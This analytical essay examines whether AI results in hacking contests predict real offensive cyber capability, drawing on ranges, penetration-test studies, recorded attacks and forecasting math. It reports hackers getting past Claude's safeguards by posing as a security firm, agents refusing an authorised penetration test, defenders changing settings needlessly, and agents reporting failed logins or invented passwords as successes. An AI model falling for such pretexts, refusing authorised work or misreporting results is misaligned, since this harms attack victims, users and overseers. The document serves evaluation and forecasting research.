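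Twelve matches were draws, most often because neither side captured a flag or lost any service points. The researchers attribute three of the 11 wins to captured flags. But their results show that in two of those three, both sides captured a flag of the same value and the winner kept its services running better. Service points therefore decided ten of the 11 wins, and in six of those ten neither attacker got into the other side's machine. The defending agents often changed settings that had nothing wrong with them, so they may have caused much of the disruption themselves.

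The attacking agents got in on 13 of 46 attempts. The defending agents fixed at least one flaw in 25 of 46 cases, but they did so without any loss of service in only 11, and the attacker also failed to get in in only seven of those. Balassone and colleagues conclude that neither attack nor defence had a significant advantage once defenders had to keep services running. This may not hold elsewhere, because fifteen minutes is very short for an attack of several steps, the defenders started with full control of their machines, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents.

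The matches are more informative about what an attack-defence ranking measures. Under these rules, a team of agents could have placed well in a tournament by leaving its own machine alone, without breaking into anyone else's. Adding an opponent made the score a worse measure of offensive skill, even though it made the contest more like real conflict.

### Adding detection

StealthCup, a contest run by the Austrian Institute of Technology, made detection part of the score. *StealthCup* (Kern, Steffan and colleagues, 2025) describes how 12 teams, of 52 people in total, attacked copies of a company network connected to industrial equipment. Detection software monitored each copy, and every alert added a penalty based on its severity. The teams had two objectives, to take control of the office network and to put a simulated water pump's controller into an unsafe state. Teams that took control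 of the office network were ranked by lowest penalty.

Eight teams took control of the office network. Only one of them, Team 2, went on to reach the pump without being given passwords for the industrial network, and it won the overall prize. It had concentrated on finishing rather than avoiding detection, and it came last for stealth on the office network. Its rank therefore depended on how much detection counted, and an ordinary scoreboard would have shown only that it got furthest. Team 2 might have been much stealthier if it had tried, so its stealth rank reflects its strategy as well as its ability.

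The contest results also suggest that monitoring hinders attackers less than one might expect. The organisers tested seven configurations of detection software, and 11 of the 32 attack techniques examined triggered no alert in any of them. In the records of two of the three teams analysed, more than 90% of the alerts from one open-source system were false alarms, so a defender would have had to find the real ones among them.

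StealthCup was still more forgiving than a guarded network. Players could see the alerts they set off almost immediately and change their approach, which a real intruder usually can't. The organisers had switched off automatic blocking, and teams could start over, once without penalty and then with a multiplied penalty. Kern and colleagues support their claim of realism by comparing the contest with a US government advisory on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking group. Players used all 28 of the group's techniques that were possible on the test network. This is decent evidence that the players behaved like intruders, but the organisers had designed the network around common attack methods, so some overlap was likely.

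The paper describes no AI entrants. Agents that run many commands quickly might set off a lot of alerts, or they might be good at avoiding alerts when instructed to. An agent's placement in an ordinary contest doesn't show which is true, because the agent had no reason to avoid them.

### A contest with human attackers

The 2026 National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition had live human attackers, but it tested AI as a defender. Anthropic's agents worked mostly without human help and came seventh of 11. Teams lost points when the attackers got into their machines and stole data. The agents finished ahead of four of the ten student teams, which was a fairly good result because every student team had won a regional contest. The Star's article concludes that AI systems can't yet match even the country's most promising computer science students, which is too strong given that result.

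The AI team's placement also depends partly on who attacked it, which the final ranking doesn't show. Two of the professionals, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, attacked the AI team, while their colleagues attacked the students. Cowen and Anderson relied heavily on Claude Code, so the AI team may have faced faster or slower attacks than the student teams did.

Seventh place measures defence, so it isn't evidence that Claude is a mediocre attacker. A defender has to keep many services running and notice intrusions among ordinary activity, while an attacker may need only one way in. The contest's evidence about offence comes from the attackers' use of Claude, which the scoreboard didn't rank. Cowen said that the agents were only as good as the people using them. Both attackers gave them narrow tasks and watched for serious mistakes, so their success is evidence about experts working with AI.

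### From contest skill to job skill

Defenders of contests as evidence can argue that good players often become good security professionals. If contest results predict how well people do at work, perhaps they also predict how well an AI would do in operations. To show that they predict people's performance at work, a study would have to record the contest results of both strong and weak players and compare how they later do in their jobs. A list of champions with impressive jobs isn't enough.

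Such studies are hard to do well. If a company hires only people with high contest scores, its staff will differ little in contest skill, and the correlation between contest scores and job performance will be weaker among them than among all applicants. Job performance is also hard to measure, because a security tester who finds few flaws may be bad at the job or may have had clients with good defences.

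StealthCup allows a small test of whether professional experience helps in a contest. Six of the nine teams from professional security companies took control of the office network, as did two of the three academic teams. The proportions are the same, but with only three academic teams, this is very weak evidence that professional experience made no difference. Some of the professional teams also came from companies whose staff may not break into networks for a living.

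Even a strong correlation in people would not support the inference from scoreboard to world as it is usually drawn. Suppose that contest skill and job skill both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r. Then:

expected job skill = r × contest skill

where both are measured in standard deviations from the average. A person at the 95th percentile in contests is about 1.64 standard deviations above average. If r were 0.5, the expected job skill would be 0.82 standard deviations above average, or about the 79th percentile. Someone in the top 5% of a contest would, on this assumption, be at about the edge of the top fifth at work. Only a perfect correlation would make "top 5%" mean the same thing in both places.

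The correlation may also be different for AI. People tend to acquire contest skill along with other abilities. Someone who has spent ten years learning to solve hard challenges has probably also run servers, worked with other people's networks and learned when to leave something alone, so a contest can predict those abilities without testing them. An AI may have learned to solve the challenges without acquiring the other abilities. Claude scored well on short puzzles in 2025, but in a long defensive exercise it abandoned the task and wrote philosophy, which few human contestants with the same score would have done.

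Brunswik's data show how much a correlation can depend on the group in which it is measured. In one survey of 93 objects, the size of an object's image on the eye had a correlation of only 0.08 with its distance. When he left out objects smaller than ten centimetres, the correlation became −0.34, so a larger image was a moderately useful sign that the object was near. Moving from human contestants to AI agents changes the group much more than leaving out some small objects does.

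The penetration testing survey reports that developers now use contest challenges to train agents as well as to test them. An agent trained this way may get better at contests without getting equally better at everything else an attack requires. Such training can also teach more general skills. The survey lists an agent, Pentest-R1, whose training on contest challenges improved its performance on multi-step penetration tests, although its developers measured this in contest-style environments.

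It would be better to test the same AI agents in a contest and in realistic operations, and measure directly how well their results in the two correlate. But the number of agents would overstate the amount of evidence, because many of them use the same few models. The 12 AI entries in Tang and colleagues' campus contest, for example, combined three models with four harnesses. If one model happened to be good at both puzzles and operations, every agent built on it would raise the correlation.

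## Results outside contests: test networks, real systems and recorded attacks

The most direct test of the sixth premise is to see how systems that have done well on contest-type challenges perform elsewhere. Nobody has yet done this with enough independent systems to calculate a useful correlation. However, several groups have run the same models on both puzzles and networks, and since 2025 companies and governments have described real attacks in which AI did much of the work.

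### Ten professionals on a university network

For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, researchers got permission to look for flaws in a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to search for about ten hours, starting with an ordinary student's access.

The researchers also built a harness called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model gives tasks to several agents at once and a separate checker tries to reproduce each flaw before the system reports it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used Claude Sonnet 4 to carry out the tasks and a changing set of models as supervisor. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

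Each valid flaw earned points for how serious it was and how difficult it was to find and exploit. The table shows the best professional and every agent that found anything:

| Entrant | Place among 15 | Valid reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1st | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mostly Claude Sonnet 4 | 2nd | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7th | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11th | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
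| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14th | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15th | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since it would have come second on seriousness alone and third on either difficulty or the number of valid flaws. But GPT-5 in the CyAgent harness finished below every professional, so someone could cite the same study to claim that AI beats experts or that it loses to all of them.

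Three more agents found nothing. Incalmo got stuck while surveying the network, and MAPTA and Claude Code refused the task. Palisade's Claude Code agent had solved 19 of 20 challenges in AI vs. Humans earlier that year, so a high contest score didn't guarantee that the same tool would attempt a real network. The refusals were easy to avoid, though, since ARTEMIS used the same underlying models with different prompts and neither version refused.

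ARTEMIS was also more prone to false alarms than the professionals. Of the professionals' 71 reports, 69 were valid, compared with 15 of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS. ARTEMIS sometimes tried a default password and mistook the server's "OK" response for a successful login, when the server was only sending it back to the login page. A contest scoreboard would have rejected the wrong answer at once, but an attacker on a real network might take several more steps based on the mistake before noticing it.

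ARTEMIS also missed flaws that it was able to exploit. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control Windows machines through a remote-access web page. ARTEMIS, which couldn't use graphical pages well, reported minor faults in the same product and moved on. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each at least once. They concluded that it mainly struggled to recognise where a flaw might be. A CTF challenge gives every player a similar hint, so a contest would mostly have tested the part of the job that ARTEMIS did well.

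Working without a browser occasionally helped. Both versions broke into an old server with outdated encryption that modern browsers reject. The professionals gave up on it when the page wouldn't load.

The study also allows a small, direct test of whether puzzle scores predict results on a network. On the Cybench challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. On the university network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. With CyAgent, GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 by about 11 percentage points on Cybench but scored slightly below it on the network.

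Each system ran only once, so some of this could be luck, but a plausible explanation for the harness's effect is that it changes how long an agent keeps working. CyAgent stopped in just under two hours and Codex in under 20 minutes, while ARTEMIS kept notes and a task list and continued for the full 16 hours. Stopping early hurts an agent's results far more on 8,000 machines than on a short puzzle. If this explanation is right, contest results will be least informative about the long, open-ended work that takes up much of a real attack.

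The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional's average pay. Ten hours of it would still have cost about $590, less than a third of what the researchers paid each participant. The paper's abstract includes the second-place result and a cost of $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh.

The test was easier than a real attack in one important respect, because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The developers may also have had an advantage over the professionals, since an appendix says they designed a second version of the harness after studying how one participant had approached this network. If the second-placed run used that version, its harness reflected some experience with the target.

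### Expert puzzles and a 32-step attack

AISI has tested many more models on both kinds of task, with less variation in the harness. Its narrow tasks are CTF-style challenges at four levels, the highest of which typically requires at least ten years' experience in security. Its range The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 machines. An agent starts with no passwords and has to reach a protected database. This takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

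The figures below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A dash means that neither source gives the figure.

| Model | Expert challenges | Complete runs of The Last Ones | Average steps, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 | About 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 of 10 | 22 |
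| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 | 16 or fewer |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | None reported | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0 of 10 | 16 |

The two models with the best puzzle scores were also the first two to complete the range, as the sixth premise predicts. The gaps between these two models are too small to rank them. All four percentages are consistent with 105 attempts per model, for example five at each of 21 challenges. If that was the total, GPT-5.5 had three more successful attempts than Mythos. AISI had first reported 73% for Mythos. On the range, the difference was one completed run out of ten, which is equally weak evidence.

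The zeros are also less conclusive than they look, because a model with a 20% chance of finishing each run would fail all ten about one time in nine. The average number of steps is a better measure because it includes partial progress, and the gap between 16 and 22 steps suggests a real difference.

Even a strong association between puzzle scores and range results would be hard to interpret, because newer models tend to be better at everything. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, puzzle scores might predict range results mainly because both rise with general ability. The scores would still be good enough for someone who only wants a prediction, but the prediction would fail for a system unusually good at puzzles for its general ability, such as one its developers had trained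 on contest challenges.

Two models that anyone can download were worse at a long attack than their scores on narrow tasks suggested. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 narrow tasks. On the range The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, getting only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model.

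AISI treats the range comparison as the weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than puzzles. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or loses track of a long plan. The puzzle comparison is limited too, since only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level. Still, both models err in the same direction. Both are also cheap to run. AISI puts a full-length run on the range at $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for either version of Opus.

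The Last Ones had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks after somebody had given it access. The range was also becoming too easy. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos completed six runs, up from three. The newer version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on industrial equipment, which it did in three of ten attempts.

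### Defended networks

In September 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen published a ranking of nine American and nine Chinese models. Half the test was finding flaws in programs without their source code, and half was breaking into a defended company network. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that the firm used the network's logs and sensors to establish what each model had done, rather than the models' accounts. It gave the models almost no harness, just a machine on which they could issue one command at a time.

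Claude Mythos came first with a score of 80. It was the only model to take over the network from outside without a stolen password, and it gained administrator control on every attempt when Booz Allen supplied one. When the firm gave the 15th-ranked model a harness built for attacks, that model matched Mythos. Ranking models without harnesses may therefore be a poor guide to what attackers can do, since attackers can add a harness too. ARTEMIS suggests the same, although in Tang and colleagues' campus contest the harness mattered a great deal even for puzzles.

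To get past the ceiling on its own tests, AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. The work took five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has separately administered areas for office work, management and research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that monitors each machine for malicious activity. Unlike The Last Ones, it contains no flaws planted for the agent to find. An agent starts with a connection to the network but no account on it, and must gain administrator control of the research area.

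AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts, and the times and costs below are medians:

| Model | Successful runs | Time | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
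| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The agents got in by doing original research, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They tested hypotheses about the protected services and built or repaired their own tools. This is the clearest evidence so far that the best models can do more than solve prepared puzzles.

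*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the long list of caveats in AISI's technical report. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. Nobody watched the alerts or tried to remove the agent. An important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well on the simulated machines, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services directly, instead of first breaking into an outer machine as AISI had intended.

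Because of the router mistake, Zero Energy is weak evidence about the first stage of an attack. The mistake probably doesn't explain the models' success in the later stages, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably could have used it too and failed every time. The range may have been harder than a real company's network in other ways, because it had no real users who might reuse a password and none of the forgotten old machines found in most large networks.

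The lack of defenders is a more serious gap, but many real organisations also fail to notice intruders. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes the US cybersecurity agency's authorised tests of two infrastructure operators. Its human testers gained broad control at both, and only one organisation detected and contained the initial intrusion. A range without defenders may be fairly realistic for targets like the other organisation.

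GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, which would be very unlikely if its true success rate there were much below 75%. But the runs were all on one network, and it had none of the cloud services that most companies now use.

### Real software without planted flaws

The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to run GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tasks, and published the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The Atomic Challenges are narrow, well-defined tasks, so they are the closest of the three to a contest. CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios that require planning and recovery from mistakes. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on current software and hardware, in which the model is given an objective but there is no deliberately planted flaw or predetermined route to it.

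| Task set | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

In the first two rows, GPT-5.6 Sol already scored close to the maximum, so it and GPT-6 Astra might have finished only a few places apart in a contest of similar difficulty. But on real software, GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol, and only one of the two models succeeded on Zero Energy, which it did in every attempt.

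Small differences on single steps can also turn into large ones over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and fails if any of them fails:

chance of finishing = (chance of completing one step)²⁰

If an attack takes 20 steps and every step must succeed, an agent that completes 90% of steps finishes about 12% of attacks, and one that completes 99% finishes about 82%. The two agents would score almost equally well on a set of separate puzzles. Real attackers can retry a failed step or go around it, so the true effect is smaller, but it still helps explain why agents with similar scores on narrow tasks can get very different results on a test network.

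The evasion row, which covers the skill of avoiding detection, is an exception. Neither model was near the ceiling, and the better model had hardly improved. Contests rarely test evasion, and AISI's ranges didn't test it either. If the result holds more widely, agents are getting much better at breaking in without getting better at avoiding detection, and a rising contest rank would reflect only the improvement in breaking in. However, Irregular's whole Atomic set has only 22 challenges, so the evasion scores are based on few tasks.

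FrontierCyber also shows how hard it is to predict which challenges will be difficult for an AI. Irregular sorted the challenges into tiers by predicted difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges and 17% of the Hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, but did better on Hard (39%) than on Medium (30%). Neither model solved any in the highest tier, Elite. That is a real limit as of these tests, but the lower tiers are at best a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI.

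While attempting the challenges, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days. One let anyone who could connect to a widely used database program over the network take control of it. Another was in a common web browser, but Irregular had disabled a barrier that normally contains such an attack, so in practice an attacker would need a second flaw to get past it. Discoveries of this kind earn prizes at Pwn2Own, but the browser case shows why it matters which protections were on during a test.

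OpenAI and its testers use "hardened" for targets of different strength. OpenAI defines its "Critical" capability level partly as devising and carrying out new kinds of attack against hardened targets, given only a general goal. According to Constantin, AISI said that the Zero Energy results support a Critical rating for both GPT-6 models, but Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Both findings can be right, because Zero Energy was well designed but lacked a major Windows protection and had no one to respond to alerts.

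### Attacks that companies and governments have recorded

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The hackers chose the targets, built a system around the model, and persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Claude then searched for weaknesses, exploited them and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of decisions in each intrusion. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, much as ARTEMIS reported failed logins as successful.

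Anthropic's own estimate is that AI did 80% to 90% of the work in this campaign by volume. The hackers still did the parts that contest organisers do for every entrant, such as picking the target. The estimate also doesn't show how much the hackers would have achieved without Claude, since a state group may already have had people who could do the same work more slowly.

Some models have since broken into real systems without an attacker directing them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), from the news site The Record, describes security tests in the summer of 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta did this. In most cases they used basic means, including reusing exposed passwords or keys. The evaluators supplied the models and the initial task, so these incidents aren't evidence of how criminals work. They do show that models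 can get into systems that nobody prepared for them, and that doing so may take little of the ingenuity that an expert contest rewards.

By November 2026 the NCSC was describing deliberate attacks of the same unsophisticated kind. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. The attackers used ready-made harnesses that developers had built for authorised security testing, and ran them with cheap open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

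The most prominent of these harnesses, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC says the harnesses are faster and search more exhaustively than people working without such tools, and cost little to run. But it also says that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that basic security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, so they were easy to detect. This fits Irregular's flat scores for evasion, although attackers using weaker models might be noisy for other reasons.

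These reports suggest that many real attacks are closer in difficulty to an easy contest than to PlaidCTF. But easy contests don't test whether an agent can search thousands of organisations for a forgotten key, so a good result in one doesn't directly measure the threat.

### What the reports leave out

Official descriptions of the trend changed quickly. On 22 September, Martin wrote that software companies were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) again reported that discoveries of flaws had surged without a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise".

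The statements may not conflict. Attackers who switch to AI tools increase the number of AI-assisted attacks without necessarily increasing the total, and attacks that reuse a stolen key don't exploit a newly discovered flaw. But the NCSC's description, as Martin reports it, includes no counts, so readers can't tell how large the rise was.

What gets recorded about an attack depends partly on who reports it. An AI company can see how people misuse its own models, but it can't see what they do with a model they have downloaded. Anthropic's account therefore describes in detail what Claude did, while the NCSC can describe the tools that attackers favour but gives little detail on how people and AI split the work. Companies that sell both AI and protection against it also have commercial reasons to publicise dramatic cases.

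Detection also biases the record, because investigators are most likely to recognise AI when it behaves unlike a person, for example by trying thousands of things very quickly. A slower agent directed by an expert could look like an ordinary intruder or go undetected, so the recorded attacks probably overrepresent clumsy ones. Some reports may instead overstate AI's role. A victim may prefer to blame a powerful AI for an intrusion that began with a reused password, and some attacks counted as AI-assisted may have needed the AI very little.

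The most serious gap in the accounts of real attacks is the number of failures. A contest publishes how many teams entered and how many challenges each one missed. Apart from Anthropic's figure of about 30 targets, the accounts include almost no information about how often agents failed. Without that number, nobody can calculate a success rate to compare with a contest score.

### Contest results and what followed

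Dates are easier to establish than success rates. The table sets some contest results beside later events outside contests:

| Contest result | Later result elsewhere |
|---|---|
| April 2025: Claude solves nothing at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier | September 2025: Anthropic detects the espionage campaign that used Claude. December 2025: the ARTEMIS paper reports second place for a system running mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 |
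| November 2025: the best AI team at NeuroGrid solves 32 of 36 challenges, behind a human team with all 36 | April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs |
| March 2026: Veria Labs' agent comes first at BSidesSF | September 2026: no rise in attacks comparable to the rise in patches. November 2026: the NCSC reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks |
| July 2026: an autonomous entrant comes 18th of 21 in Codegate's general final | November 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra completes Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs |

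The table can't show that one result predicted another, because the systems, and usually the models, differ between the two columns. It does show that some obvious readings of the contests would have been badly wrong. Claude scored zeros in April 2025, yet it was useful to attackers within about five months. The models had improved by then, but the work was also different. The hackers needed help with many fairly ordinary tasks, which expert contests leave out.

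The Codegate result would have been misleading in the same direction. "AI has yet to surpass humans" fairly described a contest against some of the world's best teams, who were apparently using AI themselves, but four months later a newer model could take over a carefully designed network for $168.

The BSidesSF result could have misled in the other direction. An AI entry took first place in March 2026, but the NCSC dates the marked rise in attacks from September. AISI showed in April that a model could attack a weakly defended network, so a lack of frontier capability probably doesn't explain the whole delay. Attackers also needed a model they could use without losing their accounts, and a harness somebody else had built. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model AISI had tested, came out in June, and by the autumn criminals could combine a cheap open model with Artex or one of its competitors.

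## How a forecaster should weight a placement

A forecaster who took the Codegate or BSidesSF result literally would have made a bad prediction, but one who ignored contests altogether would have thrown away some evidence. Suppose the question is whether an AI can take control of a well-protected company network that nobody is watching, and the news is that it finished in the top 5% of a hacking contest. How far the forecast should move depends on how surprising that finish would be if the AI couldn't do it. The likelihood ratio measures this:

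likelihood ratio = chance of the placement if the AI has the ability ÷ chance of the placement if it lacks the ability

A ratio of 1 means that the placement is equally likely either way, so it gives no reason to change the forecast. To use any other ratio, the forecaster works in odds, meaning the probability that the AI has the ability divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

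A forecaster has to specify which ability they are assessing, because the same placement can be stronger evidence for one ability than for another. Solving reverse engineering puzzles is some evidence that an AI can exploit a known flaw, but almost no evidence that it can avoid detection.

### From six premises to two probabilities

The six premises behind the inference from scoreboard to world can help a forecaster to estimate the two chances in the ratio:

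1. Replace the rank with the number of challenges solved, the number of active teams, the ties and the hours played. If a tie-break put the AI in the top 5%, use the tied group instead.
2. Find out who the human teams were and whether they used AI. Beginners make a high placement likely even for a weak AI, while experts running their own agents can push a strong AI down the table.
3. Compare the challenges with the ability in question. Offline cryptography puzzles have little to do with company networks.
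4. Check whether the agent could have known or looked up the solutions, and whether anyone read its logs.
5. List the model, harness, budget and human help, and decide whether the attacker one is worried about would have them.
6. List what the contest left out, such as searching for a target or escaping notice, and ask how often an AI that solves the puzzles would fail at those things.

The ratio for a good placement is the chance that an AI with the ability would place well, divided by the chance that an AI without it would. Anything that helps an AI without the ability place well, or makes an AI with it place badly, brings this ratio closer to 1, so a long list of such caveats usually means a small update.

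### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Before hearing any result, the forecaster gives a 20% probability, or odds of 0.25, that the AI can take over the well-protected network. The table shows how three tests would change that probability.

| Test | Chance of success with the ability | Chance of success without it | Ratio | Forecast after success | Forecast after failure |
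|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% in an easy open contest | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| Top half of an expert contest | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 60% | 16% |
| Takeover of a hardened cyber range | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 67% | 5% |

Success on the range is much stronger evidence of the ability than doing well in the easy contest, even though an AI with the ability is slightly more likely to do well in the contest. This is because six in ten AIs that lack the ability would still do well in the easy contest, while only one in ten would succeed on the range.

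Failure in the easy contest lowers the forecast to 6%, so a loss can be informative even when a win would be weak evidence. This assumes that the AI caused the failure. Palisade's agents did badly at Cyber Apocalypse largely because their harness couldn't reach remote machines, and a forecaster who knew this should have lowered the forecast much less. Failure in the expert contest, such as Claude's zeros in 2025, hardly changes the forecast, because most AIs with the ability would fail there too.

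The bottom number is both the most important and the hardest to estimate. If 80% of AIs without the ability could finish in the top 5% of the easy contest, success would raise the forecast to only 22%, compared with 43% if 30% could. Real results can help a forecaster estimate this share. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85% or more on Irregular's narrow tasks in attacking networks and exploiting flaws but never completed the Zero Energy range, so an AI can score high on narrow tasks without being able to take over a hardened network.

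### Repeated placements

If the same AI finishes in the top 5% of five easy contests, the placements aren't independent, so a forecaster can't simply multiply by 1.5 for each one. Doing so would give a ratio of about 7.6 and a forecast of 65%, nearly as high as after success on the hardened range.

An AI that lacks the ability but is good at easy puzzles will probably do well in all five contests for that same reason. In the extreme case, 60% of AIs without the ability always reach the top 5% and the other 40% never do, while 90% of those with the ability always do. Five placements are then exactly as likely as one, so the forecast stays at 27%. More realistically, some luck is involved. If an AI that has already finished well once has a 98% chance of doing so again with the ability and a 95% chance without it, four more good finishes raise the forecast only to about 30%.

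The five results show that the AI is reliably good at easy puzzles. A forecaster would learn more about networks from a single result of a different kind. The same caution applies to placements by different systems that use the same model.

Selective announcements weaken the evidence further. Suppose a developer enters its AI in three contests, with luck independent in each, and announces only that the AI finished in the top 5% of at least one. Given the chances in the table, 99.9% of AIs with the ability could make that announcement, and so could 93.6% of those without it. The ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.07, and the forecast rises only from 20% to 21%. A developer that names its contests in advance, or publishes its bad results as Anthropic did, gives forecasters much stronger evidence.

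### Estimating a time horizon from a contest

A contest produces more information than its ranking. Organisers know which challenges the AI solved and how long people took on each one, and a forecaster can combine the two to estimate the AI's time horizon. The usual method comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

probability of a solve = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

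Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the AI's time horizon at a 50% success rate, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, an AI with a horizon of one hour solves 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. If another 4,000 beginners registered, the horizon wouldn't change, as long as the solve times still came from people of similar skill.

Petrov and Volkov used this method to estimate a horizon of about one hour for Cyber Apocalypse, with the median human solve time for each challenge as t. Because the field ranged from casual players to professionals, they also recalculated the horizon with different shares of the leading teams counted as experts. They report that the estimates stayed at "a similar order of magnitude", so the estimates could still differ severalfold. They describe the hour as a median participant's effort in the text, but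 the label on their main graph refers to the top 1% of human teams, so the figure is best treated as rough.

The method has biases in both directions. People who never solved a challenge have no solve time, so the median for a hard challenge comes only from people good enough to finish it. This makes hard challenges look shorter than they are for a typical participant, which lowers the estimate of the AI's horizon. But the clock starts when a participant first opens a challenge and keeps running while they sleep, eat or work on something else, which raises the estimate. CAI's early stop may have lowered it.

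In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*, Peters (2025) estimated a horizon of six minutes for the best models of June 2025, a tenth of Petrov and Volkov's figure. Peters gave the models one attempt at each task and relied heavily on the times of the fastest human teams. In a discussion of *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), Peters agreed that using the fastest times could be a significant reason for the low result. The same challenge might count as a six-minute task if a champion's time is used, and perhaps as an hour-long task if an ordinary player's time is used.

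AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the horizon grew from under ten minutes at the start of 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling at least roughly every eight months. A later AISI post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, used a stricter success rate of 80% and estimated a shorter doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. In 2026, Lyptus Research tested ten professionals and estimated a horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

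| Estimate | Source of human times | Success rate | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and Volkov, March 2025 | Contest participants | 50% | About 1 hour | – |
| Peters, June 2025 | Mainly the fastest teams, and estimates based on them | 50% | 6 minutes | About 5 months |
| AISI, mid-2025 | Expert estimates | 50% | Over 1 hour | 8 months at most |
| AISI, February 2026 | Timed experts for over a third of tasks, estimates for the rest | 80% | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7 months |
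| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Study with ten professionals | 50% | About 3 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |

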